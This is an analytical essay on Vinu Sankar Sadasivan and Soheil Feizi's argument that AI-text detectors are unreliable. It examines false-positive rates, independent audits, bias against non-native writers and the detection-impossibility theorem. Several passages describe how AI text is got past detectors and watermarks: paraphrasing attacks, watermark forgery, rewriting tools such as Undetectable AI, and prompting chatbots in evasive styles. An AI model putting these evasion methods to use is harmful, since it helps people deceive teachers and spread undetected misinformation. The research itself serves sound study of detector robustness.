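# Vinu Sankar Sadasivan's public case against relying on AI-text detectors

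## What Sadasivan and Feizi argued in public

Vinu Sankar Sadasivan is a computer scientist who did his doctorate at the University of Maryland from 2021 to 2025. Since March 2023, he and his doctoral adviser, Soheil Feizi, have argued that AI-text detectors are too unreliable to justify accusing a student of cheating, and too easy to evade to control machine-written misinformation. These detectors score how likely it is that a passage came from a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) noted that people who use AI writing tools heavily can often recognise AI prose without a detector. But few people have that skill and individual judgments vary, so schools and other institutions that need to make many consistent decisions use detectors.

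The case began with a preprint, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), by Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues. Sadasivan is its first author and Feizi its last. In his dissertation, *Robustness, Detectability, and Data Privacy in AI* (2025), Sadasivan writes that he led the work, formulated the ideas and ran the experiments for all his first-author papers. Feizi gave most of the quotes that newspapers and the university's press office printed, including most of the boldest. Sadasivan's public remarks are fewer, later and generally milder.

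### Four kinds of detector, two kinds of error

In a 2025 interview on the MLOps Community podcast, *Robustness, Detectability, and Data Privacy in AI*, which shares its title with the dissertation, Sadasivan sorted detectors into four kinds. He thinks most tools on the market are trained classifiers. To build one, a developer collects passages labelled as human-written or AI-written and trains a neural network to tell them apart. OpenAI built one in 2019 to recognise the output of its GPT-2 model. Sadasivan and colleagues pointed out that such a classifier needs fresh training for each new language model.

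Statistical, or "zero-shot", tests need no training of their own. The tester runs the passage through an existing language model and measures how probable each successive word is under that model. Language models generate text by picking probable words, so their output tends to score high, while people make less predictable choices. DetectGPT, a test from 2023, checks whether the passage sits near a local peak of probability, where small rewordings make it less probable.

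A company that runs a chatbot can also store everything the chatbot writes and search those records for a suspect passage. Or it can add a text watermark, which nudges the model towards a secretly chosen part of its vocabulary at each word, so that a matching detector can count how often a passage follows the pattern. Both methods need the company's cooperation. A teacher with an essay of unknown origin usually has only the text, and so can use only trained classifiers and statistical tests.

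A detector can make two kinds of error. It can flag human writing as AI-written, which is a false positive or type I error, or it can fail to flag AI text, which is a type II error. Its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags, and its true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that it correctly flags. Most detectors produce a score, so someone has to choose the cut-off above which a text is flagged. Raising the cut-off reduces false positives but lets more AI text through. A teacher can't tell from a single accuracy figure, such as the "up to 99.98 percent" that Glover, in *Top 6 AI Detection Tools*, reports from the detection company Winston AI, how the errors divide between the two types.

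On the podcast, Sadasivan treated the cut-off as partly a business decision. He said a vendor might earn more by catching more plagiarists but could also get a bad reputation for falsely accusing students.

### The public record, 2023 to 2025

The five Maryland researchers posted their preprint on 17 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. They described attacks that got AI text past detectors, proved a limit on any detector's performance that tightens as AI text becomes more like human text, and showed how to forge a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues hoped the results would "open an honest conversation in the community" about using AI-generated text ethically and reliably. In the introduction, they wrote more bluntly that deploying vulnerable detectors was "*not* the right solution" to the misuse of AI, because it could cause harm of its own, such as false accusations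 of plagiarism.

Press coverage began the same month, according to the dates on Sadasivan's homepage, and some of it conflated separate findings. TechSpot described the detection problem as "destined to be left unsolved" and reported that paraphrasing erases watermarks completely, although the watermark detector in the preprint was still 80 percent accurate after one of the two paraphrasing models was used. It also quoted Feizi as saying that "we may never be able to reliably say" whether a human or an AI wrote a text.

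Feizi gave his fullest account on 30 May 2023, in the University of Maryland's *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?* "Current detectors of AI aren't reliable in practical scenarios," he said, and he explained how both kinds of error affect the people involved. A few days later, Geoffrey Fowler quoted him in a Washington Post column, *Detecting AI May Be Impossible. That's a Big Problem For Teachers*. Feizi told Fowler that the publicly available detectors "have a very high false-positive rate, and can be pretty easily evaded." He also proposed a far stricter error limit for detectors used on students. Another 2023 University of Maryland article, *Researchers Develop and Test AI Text-Detector Tools*, reported that he was particularly worried about students who write in English as a second language, because he thought detectors were more likely to flag them wrongly.

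Most of Sadasivan's own appearances came after this. His CV lists a talk at Google Research in November 2023, "Hardness of AI Text Detection", and one at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in May 2024, "Can AI-Generated Content be Reliably Detected?" The magazine IEEE Spectrum interviewed him as an expert on text detection in February 2024. By August 2024 he had also spoken to Built In, a technology news site, and the University of Maryland's *AI Detection* had repeated his remarks. "You cannot completely rely on these tools, especially for sensitive applications," he told Built In, adding that "we should be really careful when deploying them in practice."

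The podcast, which MLOps Community posted in February 2025, is Sadasivan's longest statement in his own words. By then he had spent a summer working on watermarking at Meta's Paris laboratory and had moved to Google DeepMind as a student researcher. Asked about tools that report what percentage of a text is AI-generated, he declined to call them "bullshit" but said people should not rely on them completely.

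Sadasivan defended his PhD on 20 May 2025 (*PhD Defense*, 2025). At the end of that month, Feizi told CBS Saturday Morning that detectors are often unreliable and should be used with caution in high-stakes academic cases, according to *Feizi Interviewed by CBS on AI Text Detectors* (2025). The article is from TRAILS, a federally funded institute for trustworthy AI to which he belongs. In June, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues released another attack paper, *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025). They reported that existing detectors remain vulnerable to a strong adversary, but also proposed using the attack to produce training data for more robust detectors.

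### The case as four claims

In their papers and interviews, Sadasivan and Feizi argued that false accusations do too much harm, detectors are easy to evade, better models will make detection harder, and watermarks can be removed and forged. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

The harm of false accusations gives the case its public force. In the University of Maryland interview, Feizi said that a wrong verdict can be extremely damaging and is often impossible to dispute once a teacher or publisher has made the accusation. That seems right, since a student has no obvious way to prove that no machine was involved. His example of a false positive was a detector that had flagged the US Constitution. This is memorable but a poor guide to student essays, because the Constitution appears many times in language models' training data, so any test based on predictable wording will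 tend to score it as machine-like.

Feizi told The Washington Post that detectors have a very high false positive rate, but he had not measured this in the preprint. He and his coauthors had disguised AI text and forged watermarks; they had not run detectors on a large set of ordinary student essays to count how many were wrongly flagged. The university's later article went further than Feizi, reporting that he and his students had "proved" the claim.

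Their experiments bear much more directly on evasion. A paraphrasing attack rewords AI-written text with another model so that a detector no longer flags it. Feizi told the University of Maryland that paraphrasing takes even the best detector from 100 percent accuracy to "the randomness of a coin flip". That describes the worst of their results. For the watermark detector, Sadasivan and colleagues had reported a fall from 97 percent to between 57 and 80 percent, depending on the paraphraser and its settings. Still, a detector that misses a fifth of lightly reworded AI text does little to stop someone who can try again. Sadasivan told Glover that "it's always possible" for an attacker to evade detection.

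Sadasivan explained the intuition behind the prediction about better models on the podcast. Given enough samples of one person's writing, a more capable model will imitate that person more closely, leaving a detector less evidence to use. But he also said that he had been asking the main chatbots every few months to write in ways that would evade detectors, and that evading them was getting harder. Asking for the style of Donald Trump had worked about a year earlier but no longer did.

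He offered two explanations, which he called speculation. AI companies might have tuned their models to be easier to detect, perhaps under pressure from governments, or the detection companies might have improved their products. The trials were informal, and he said he could not make a study of them. They are still evidence against a simple reading of the prediction, because a company can make its chatbot more capable without making it write more like an ordinary person. He himself noticed that training for high-quality prose had made the models tend to use ornamental words.

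Sadasivan and Feizi both say that an attacker can remove watermarks from AI text or fake them in human text, though Sadasivan still thinks watermarks are worth having as a first layer of security.

### "Impossible" and "not completely"

These claims have led to two different conclusions. The strong one is that reliable detection is impossible. Sadasivan's is more practical. He argues that nobody should rely on detectors completely, especially where a mistake would be serious.

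The preprint's theorem is conditional. If a language model is good enough at matching human writing, even the best possible detector does little better than guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues wrote that this analysis aimed to "urge caution". But a page or so later they wrote that their results indicate "the impossibility of developing reliable detectors in practical scenarios", which drops the condition and makes a claim about the real world.

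Feizi's interviews show the same inconsistency. He told the University of Maryland that, given a random sentence, "theoretically, you can never reliably say" whether a person or an AI wrote it. Moments later he called it "very unlikely" that anyone would develop reliable detectors, which is a less absolute claim. A random sentence is also much harder to classify than a five-page essay.

Sadasivan has also made a strong claim, but only about people who try to evade detection. He told MLOps Community that no foolproof technique exists now against someone who really wants to beat a detector, and that "our theory shows that there will not exist anything like that." This claim doesn't address how well detectors work when a student pastes in a chatbot's answer unchanged. He acknowledged in the same passage that a watermark would catch such text very well.

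Sadasivan's wording grew more careful over time. In his dissertation, he calls the detection of AI content "a difficult task, especially as generative models improve over time", which fits the experiments better than the earlier "impossible". He says detectors vary in their sensitivity to his attacks. He still includes the theorem, but now presents it as a framework that connects detector performance to the distance between human and AI text.

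The practical conclusion doesn't depend on the theory. A detector that wrongly flags one honest essay in a hundred is already a bad sole basis for an accusation, whatever happens to language models later. Even the people who sell detectors accept this. Alex Cui, a co-founder of the detection company GPTZero, told Glover that the tools are "good but they're not perfect", and Kevin Guo, who co-founded its competitor Hive, said that they tend to have a high error rate in both directions. People still disagree about how much weight a detector's score should carry alongside other evidence, and neither "not completely" nor a refutation of the impossibility claim would settle that.

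### What they recommended instead

Neither man wanted to keep chatbots out of schools. "Banning LLMs [large language models] and apps like ChatGPT is not the answer," Feizi said in the University of Maryland interview. He wanted schools to build the tools into their teaching, and he told The Washington Post that education should stop policing the use of AI and help students learn from it. Sadasivan was more tentative, asking on the podcast whether anyone really wants to use detectors for such strict plagiarism checks and saying that people will have to learn to work with AI as a tool. Feizi's proposal would leave teachers little reason to run a detector, while Sadasivan's position would still allow them to run one and treat the result sceptically.

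To counter misinformation, Feizi suggested secondary checks, such as verifying the phone number behind a social media account or watching for suspicious patterns in how someone submits content. He had made a similar point to TechSpot about verifying the source of a text instead of the text itself. This is sensible advice against networks of fake accounts, but it helps teachers much less, because they already know which student handed in an essay and want to know how the student wrote it.

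He also thought that defences, including detectors, need to be harder to break but not foolproof, and that developers could start by closing the loopholes researchers have already found. This is consistent with his demand for an extremely low error rate in schools, despite some apparent tension, because the two concern different kinds of error. A platform can tolerate a filter that some spammers get past, since each obstacle raises their costs, but a student who did nothing wrong gets no comparable benefit from a detector that is right most of the time.

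Closing loopholes in detectors can create false positives. On the podcast, Sadasivan gave the example of Turnitin, whose software many schools use to check essays. The company had added a tool for spotting AI text that someone had run through a paraphraser. Sadasivan objected that reducing one type of error increases the other, and he agreed when the host said that going further in that direction would produce more false positives.

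## What counts as reliable enough to accuse a student

In June 2023, Feizi told The Washington Post that a detector used on students should have a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, meaning it would wrongly flag one honest essay in 10,000. He compared detectors with self-driving cars, saying nobody would accept a car that crashed 4 percent of the time, or even 1 percent. The comparison supports a strict limit but doesn't settle whether it should be one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

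"At this point, it's impossible," Feizi said of meeting his limit. He expected the limit to become even harder to meet as language models improved, because human and AI text were becoming more alike. His advice that schools stop policing AI use depends largely on detectors failing to meet the limit, because teachers can't fairly enforce a ban on AI writing if nobody can reliably tell who wrote an essay. If a detector did meet it, the advice would need other support.

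The 4 percent and 1 percent figures came from Turnitin, which had run its detector on more than 38 million student essays since that April. The company first gave a false positive rate below 1 percent, then disclosed that the rate was 4 percent when counted by sentence. Its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, said the rate for whole documents was still below 1 percent when the software labeled more than 20 percent of the text as AI writing. She gave no rate for lower scores, which Turnitin had begun to mark with an asterisk as less reliable. She conceded that the company could not eliminate the risk of false positives, and said teachers should use a score to start a conversation with the student. Turnitin advises against using its detector to accuse students, according to the ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*.

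Turnitin had one good objection to Feizi. A spokeswoman said its detector was "minimally similar" to those his group had tested, and Feizi had not tested it, because the company sells only to educational institutions. He wanted Turnitin to publish its full accuracy results and let independent researchers test the detector. He said a fair test would use real student essays on different topics and in different styles, and would report errors for each subgroup as well as overall.

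### From an error rate to a wrong accusation

Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay. AI wrote 100 of the essays, and the detector catches 90. At a false positive rate of 6.8 percent, it also flags about 61 of the 900 honest students, so about 40 percent of its flags are wrong. At 1 percent, it flags 9 honest students, and about one flag in eleven is wrong. At Feizi's 0.01 percent, it flags on average one honest student in about eleven batches of this size.

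The share of cheats matters as much as the error rate. If *p* is the share of essays that AI wrote, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

(1 − *p*)*f* ÷ [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pt*].

When *p* is small, a detector can wrongly flag many honest students and catch only a few cheats. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, reports that the share of UK undergraduates who put AI text straight into their submissions rose from 3 percent in 2024 to 12 percent in HEPI's 2026 survey. The share of essays containing such text is probably lower, since a student who does this once may not do it every time.

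| False positive rate | Honest students flagged, if AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays | Share of flags that are wrong | Share of flags that are wrong, if AI wrote only 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 61 | 40% | 71% |
| 1% | 9 | 9% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.09 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

A detector that falsely flags 1 percent of honest essays could be wrong in a quarter of its accusations at one college and a tenth at another where more students cheat. Although each flag is more trustworthy at the second college, an honest student's chance of a false flag is 1 percent per essay at both.

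Over 40 essays, a 1 percent false-positive rate gives an honest student a 33 percent chance of at least one false flag, while a 0.01 percent rate gives 0.4 percent. This assumes errors are independent, which they probably aren't. A style that triggers the detector once is likely to trigger it again, so fewer students would be falsely flagged, but those students would be flagged repeatedly. An overall average would hide this, which is a good reason for Feizi's insistence on subgroups.

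### How high was "very high"?

Feizi had not measured the "very high false-positive rate" he spoke of, because in most of the preprint's tests Sadasivan and colleagues set the detector's cut-off to produce a 1 percent false-positive rate and then measured how much AI text it missed. This gives no information about the cut-offs that commercial tools used.

In a passage that the web page *Current AI Detectors are Not Ready* reproduces, The New York Times later reported that Maryland researchers had found that a dozen detection services wrongly flagged human text about 6.8 percent of the time, on average. It quoted Feizi as saying that, at least from this analysis, detectors "are not ready to be used in practice in schools".

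The study is almost certainly Saha and Feizi's *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), which tested twelve detectors and lists false positive rates that average 6.9 percent. GLTR, one of the twelve, had a rate of 6.83 percent, and the ABA Journal attributes the Maryland figure of about 7 percent to GLTR alone. The Times may have mistaken GLTR's rate for the average, though the two are nearly the same.

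The 6.8 percent average is a poor estimate of a student's risk of being falsely flagged. Only three of the twelve detectors were commercial services: ZeroGPT at 3.7 percent, GPTZero at 7.5 percent and Pangram at zero. The other nine were research tools, and one of them, LLMDet, raised the average with a rate of 24 percent. The 300 human texts were blog posts, emails, news stories, game reviews, paper abstracts and talks, but no student essays.

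Saha and Feizi also set the cut-offs themselves, choosing the values that best separated these texts from 300 AI-written ones. For GPTZero, they flagged any text scoring 0.03 or more, which is far stricter on writers than a cut-off of 0.5. GPTZero's 7.5 percent therefore doesn't show how the product would perform as a teacher would use it.

On the other hand, the published rates may be too low. GLTR's 6.83 percent isn't possible with 300 human texts, since 20 wrong flags would give 6.67 percent and 21 would give 7. It matches 41 wrong flags out of 600, the total number of human and AI texts, and the other rates also fit 600. If Saha and Feizi divided by 600, the true rates are twice as high, except Pangram's, which is still zero.

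"Very high" is a reasonable description of several of the research tools, but the 2025 study didn't show that it fits the commercial detectors.

### Audits against the 0.01 percent limit

Testing a detector against such a low limit takes many human-written texts. If its true false positive rate is *f*, the chance that it flags none of *n* human-written texts is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A tester needs about 30,000 texts with no flags to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.01 percent, and most audits use far fewer.

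*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago audit, tested detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, about half of them from novels. At a cut-off of 0.5, Pangram wrongly flagged none of them, Originality.ai 0.11 percent and GPTZero 0.71 percent, while an open-source detector built on the language model RoBERTa flagged 95 percent. Jabarian and Imas also capped the false positive rate at 0.01 percent, which allowed no wrong flags in this sample, since a single one would be 0.05 percent. Under that cap, Pangram still missed only about 1 percent of the text from most AI models, while GPTZero and Originality.ai did much worse. The miss rate matters because a detector that never flags anything also has no false positives.

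Pangram got similar results in several 2026 tests on other kinds of writing. The research organisation Epoch AI used passages by 99 established authors, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) included research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Two larger tests used web pages. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) took them from before ChatGPT, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used a control period in which any flag should be an error. The last column below gives the highest true rate compatible with each result at 95 percent confidence.

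| Test of Pangram | Human texts | Wrong flags | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | 0 | 1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0 | 0.6% |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages | 0 | 0.15% |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | 10,000 web pages | 0 | 0.03% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | 2 | 0.03% |

Two wrong flags in 20,100 pages is a rate of 0.01 percent, which is Feizi's limit. Both that result and the 10,000-page one are for Pangram 4, a 2026 version. According to *SnapJudge* (2026), the company's own technical report gives a rate of 0.004 percent. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports 0.00 percent on its corpus for the newer Pangram 4.1.

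So at least one detector is at or near the limit on ordinary web prose. Some of the evidence comes from outside the company that sells it, but not all of it is fully independent. Pangram gave Rajendhran and colleagues research credits, and one of them co-wrote Pangram's technical report. They found a worse average across a set of standard benchmarks, 0.3 percent, which is thirty times the limit.

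Still, the evidence here goes against Feizi's forecast. Language models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026, yet the best detector came close to a standard that he expected to become harder to reach.

Other tools are less consistent. Epoch AI found no false positives from GPTZero, but Originality.ai flagged 19 of the 495 passages, 16 of them fiction. In an Authors Guild test, however, Originality.ai and Pangram reliably recognised human writing, while some other detectors got every text wrong, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. A school that reads about a good result for "AI detectors" needs to check whether it applies to the one it has bought.

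None of these samples consists of student essays. The closest substitute is in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which covers 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. Among people who applied before ChatGPT could have helped them, GPTZero flagged at least one essay for 0.8 percent of applicants and Pangram for 0.3 percent. That means GPTZero flagged at least 0.16 percent of the essays and Pangram at least 0.06 percent, which is six times Feizi's limit.

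Isley and colleagues used an older Pangram version, 3.1, so the current one may do better. They also counted only the firmest verdicts, which were GPTZero's "AI written" label with high confidence and Pangram's "AI" label. When they added GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence, its error rate per essay rose about tenfold. A school that treats every coloured bar on a report as suspicious would therefore have a much higher error rate than the headline figures.

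Two other 2026 studies were much more critical. One of them, *Trusting AI to detect AI?*, tested 13 commercial and open-source detectors on more than 280,000 real samples of coursework, theses and code. It found that the detectors did acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on short coursework and code, and concluded that they were inadequate for high-stakes assessment. This is a serious limitation because many assignments are short, although the overall finding doesn't show a school how well the best detector performs.

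The University of Florida (2026) reported that its researchers found commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". Patrick Traynor, one of the researchers, said that people's careers were at stake and that the tools could not be used to decide such cases. The title of their paper, "AI Wrote My Paper and All I Got Was This False Negative", suggests that missed AI text is a large part of the complaint. Such misses are a good reason not to trust a clean result, but Feizi's limit concerns false positives, where a detector flags human writing as AI.

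Errors also vary by subject, but not in a consistent direction. *Trusting AI to detect AI?* found a bias against science and engineering students, whose technical prose is formulaic. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 2 percent of recent chemistry abstracts and 27 percent of recent theology abstracts, though some of those authors may have used AI. So a school can't simply discount flags in one faculty. No audit here both does everything Feizi asked for and includes enough real student essays to test a 0.01 percent rate in each subgroup.

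### Students who learned English later

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found strong support for Feizi's worry about students writing in a second language. They ran several popular detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as AI-written but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer. The detectors likely erred because people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words, which makes their wording more predictable.

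Turnitin answered that it found a significant gap only in texts under its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The defence is plausible, because short texts give any detector less evidence. But the finding is Turnitin's own and covers only its detector.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, provide much more data on open detectors. They ran 13 detectors on manuscripts from an academic editing service, all written by non-native English speakers before ChatGPT. The false positive rate was zero for Binoculars, 25 percent for Fast-DetectGPT, and 100 percent for a simple test of word predictability. They then ran the detectors on versions of the same manuscripts that a native speaker had edited. The rate fell from 17 to 8 percent for MAGE but rose to 32 percent for Fast-DetectGPT, which suggests that a lack of fluency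 isn't the whole problem.

Some of these detectors are bad at recognising human writing in general. RoBERTa flagged 93 percent of the non-native manuscripts, but the RoBERTa detector in the Chicago audit did just as badly on novels, news and reviews. Park and colleagues had no comparison group of native speakers, so we can't tell from their rates how much of the error comes from language background.

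The evidence on current commercial tools is more encouraging but thin. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken the English tests TOEFL or IELTS. But only 1,580 applicants across all six years reported a language score. Even if all of them had written without AI, an error rate of 0.8 percent would produce about 13 false flags, too few to rule out a modest gap. They were also applying to a competitive graduate programme, so they probably write better English than many first-year students.

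HEPI still concludes that false positives are worst for students who learned English later. That fairly summarizes the research since 2023, but it may not hold for every detector now on sale, because the risk depends heavily on the detector. A school can't assume its own tool is free of bias until someone has tested it on these students.

### When AI only corrected the prose

The low error rates above are for text written without AI. Many students now write an essay themselves and ask a chatbot to correct it, and this was the main subject of Saha and Feizi's study. They had five language models polish the 300 human texts to varying degrees. One "extremely minor" edit to a blog post did little more than add commas and capitalise "Wednesday". After edits of this kind by Llama 2, an older model, ZeroGPT flagged 32 percent of the texts, Pangram 43 percent and GPTZero 65 percent.

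The unusually low cut-offs explain part of this, but newer studies with ordinary settings found the same problem. Rajendhran and colleagues report that Pangram 4 flagged 55 percent of human essays after a language model made minor corrections, and 94 percent after a rewrite that kept the content. The researchers had to convert Pangram's middle label, "AI-assisted", into a yes-or-no answer, which lost some of the detail in its verdicts.

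Karr and colleagues asked Google's Gemini to refine human-written abstracts. They told it to make the prose better and more human-sounding, which goes well beyond fixing grammar. Pangram then flagged 64 percent of the older abstracts and 80 percent of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent.

Whether these flags are errors depends on the school's rules. The detector has correctly found AI's wording, so the flag is right if the school bans all AI help. If the school allows help with grammar, the student has done nothing wrong and the flag is, for the school's purposes, a false positive. Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools set a strict cap on false positives, partly to spare students who use tools such as Grammarly. The results from Karr and colleagues suggest this is unlikely to work. When they raised Pangram's cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of refined recent abstracts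 that it flagged fell only from 85 to 80 percent.

This source of error can easily be larger than the one Feizi's limit covers. Suppose that 300 of the 900 honest students in the class of 1,000 used a chatbot for minor corrections that the school allows. At Pangram 4's rate of 55 percent, the detector would flag about 164 of them, compared with 90 cheats, even if it never flagged untouched human writing. HEPI's survey found that 94 percent of UK undergraduates use generative AI in some way for assessed work, so 300 may be too low.

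Students who hide their use of AI may be less likely to be accused. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI-refined and AI-written abstracts through Undetectable AI, a commercial rewriting tool, Pangram and GPTZero each flagged no more than 4 percent of the results.

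## Whether AI text must become undetectable

Rewriting tools can already get AI text past some of the best detectors. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues went further, arguing that even the best possible detector will eventually do little better than guessing. Their argument combines a correct theorem with a forecast about language models that has so far been wrong for text that nobody tries to disguise.

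### The theorem

The theorem connects how good a detector is, measured by AUROC, to how much AI and human writing differ, measured by total variation distance (TV). AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random AI-written text above a random human-written one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For any group of possible texts, the model and a person each have some chance of writing a text in that group. TV is the largest difference between those two chances that any group can give. It is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do, and 1 if no text could come from both.

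A detector with a fixed cut-off picks out one such group, the texts it flags. The model's chance of writing a flagged text is the true positive rate, and a person's chance is the false positive rate. The difference between them can't be larger than TV, so

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

Now plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. The area under this curve is the AUROC. The inequality keeps the curve below a line that starts at height TV and rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, where the false positive rate is 1 − TV. The line cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the plot, with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle from the whole square, which has an area of 1, gives

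AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can't exceed 0.68. Detecting 90 percent of AI text with 1 percent false positives requires a TV of at least 0.89. Feizi's false-positive limit of 0.01 percent raises that minimum only slightly, to just under 0.9.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives a related formula. If half the texts come from AI, no detector can have an average error rate below (1 − TV)/2. Error-free detection would need a TV of exactly 1, which means the model could never produce a text that a person might also write.

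| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text a detector could catch at 1% false positives | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 90% | 5.5% |

These are upper limits, and the best detector may not reach them. At a TV of 0.2, its AUROC could be as low as 0.60.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a detector must accuse honest students. At a TV of 0.2, it still allows a detector that never flags human writing and catches a fifth of AI text. Sadasivan and colleagues constructed an example of this kind to show that no tighter bound holds in general. When TV is low, a detector can't have both few false positives and few misses, so a school that insists on few false positives has to accept a lot of undetected AI text.

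### Does the distance shrink as models improve?

The proof does not show whether TV rises or falls over time. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that better models lower it, and supported this with two experiments. In the first, they trained small neural networks on artificial text and found that larger networks imitated it more closely. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because the networks were trained only to imitate their data, while companies also train chatbots to be helpful, polite and clear.

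The second experiment used four sizes of GPT-2. Nobody can calculate TV directly for real prose, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell GPT-2's output from web text and subtracted its false positive rate from its true positive rate. By the inequality above, TV must be at least as large as the result. This lower bound fell as the models grew, but that doesn't prove that TV fell, since the classifier may have been worse at spotting the differences that remained. The passages were only 25 to 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), far shorter than most essays.

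An earlier version of the paper also covered three GPT-3 models. Text from Curie, the most capable, was closest to human web text, but text from Babbage, the middle model, was further from it than text from Ada, the weakest.

The same method gives a very different answer for newer models. Pangram's results in Jabarian and Imas's audit put TV at roughly 0.99 or higher for most of the AI models tested, allowing for sampling error. These models were far more capable than GPT-2, yet their writing was still easy to tell from human writing. No detector could have separated the two this well if better models were bringing TV towards zero.

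According to Sadasivan and colleagues, two groups of researchers argued in 2023 that training on human feedback and the methods models use to pick words make AI prose unlike that of any particular person. Sadasivan and colleagues answered that most public models "are not designed to be stealthy". They said their main point was about people who try to evade detection, and that these people will get better at it as models advance. That's a reasonable answer, but it greatly narrows their forecast, which no longer covers what a chatbot writes by default.

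One of those groups, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, also raised a more technical objection. Language models choose words using pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting number called a seed. A model can therefore produce only a limited set of texts, and a person would almost never write one of them by chance. That makes TV close to 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out any detector. Sadasivan and colleagues replied by proving a version of the bound for detectors that run in a practical amount of time, with only a negligible correction. A perfect detector may still exist in theory, but it would take too long to run. I think this reply succeeds.

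### More text from the same writer

Within weeks, Furong Huang, also at Maryland, and her coauthors published a more optimistic answer, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi et al., 2023). They accepted the theorem but called its conclusion too conservative, because a detector can often examine more than one sample from the same source. Their example was a Twitter account with many posts.

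Suppose TV is 0.2 for a single post. Then there is some group of posts that the AI writes 20 percentage points more often than a person does, say 60 percent of the time instead of 40. Out of 200 independent posts, a bot will write about 120 from that group and a person about 80. If the detector flags accounts with more than 100, each type of error has a chance of at most 2 percent. For *n* independent samples,

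TV of all the samples together ≥ 1 − 2e^(−*n*·TV²/2),

which is at least 0.96 for 200 samples. However close AI writing gets to human writing, enough samples will separate them unless the two are identical.

The cost rises quickly, though. Halving the TV of each sample quadruples the number needed, so a TV of 0.02 would take 20,000 posts for the same guarantee. (A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), describes this growth as exponential, but in the theorem it follows the square of the distance.)

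Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news and Wikipedia text. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73 to 97 percent when it had two samples from the same source instead of one. They estimated that the best possible AUROC rose from 58 percent with single words to 97 percent with six-word phrases. The second result is less convincing because six-word phrases rarely repeat, so even two collections of human writing would look quite different by this measure.

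A single student essay doesn't meet the conditions of the argument. If each sentence counts as a sample, a 1,000-word essay has perhaps 50, and at a TV of 0.2 per sentence the formula guarantees a combined TV of only 0.26. The sentences also aren't independent. Sadasivan and colleagues pointed out that a detector that misjudges one sentence will probably misjudge others for the same reason. They added that a teacher can't reasonably ask for several versions of an essay, and that a writer can mix human and AI text, in which case the samples don't share a source.

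Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent sentences, measuring the dependence with a number ρ. It runs from 0, for independent sentences, to 1, where the earlier sentences fully determine what to expect from the next. Their proof works well for a document with many unrelated topics. But if all the sentences in an essay depend on one another, the proof gives no guarantee once ρ reaches about half of TV, or 0.1 in this example, however long the essay is.

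None of this makes a single essay undetectable. The argument about samples matters only when the total variation distance for one text is low, and Pangram's results suggest that it is high for unedited chatbot prose. Schnell sees no contradiction between the two theorems, since one concerns how close the distributions are and the other how much evidence the detector has. He notes that a teacher can also get new evidence by asking the student to explain the argument or apply it to a new example. This is more useful than collecting a term's essays, because a student may have used AI for only one of them. But it tests understanding rather than authorship, and a nervous student may do badly.

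### Searching the chatbot's records

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed searching a chatbot's stored output for passages close in meaning to the suspect text, a method that doesn't depend on style. With 15 million stored texts and a 1 percent false positive rate, the search found 97 percent of paraphrased passages in a test based on books and 80 percent in one based on Wikipedia.

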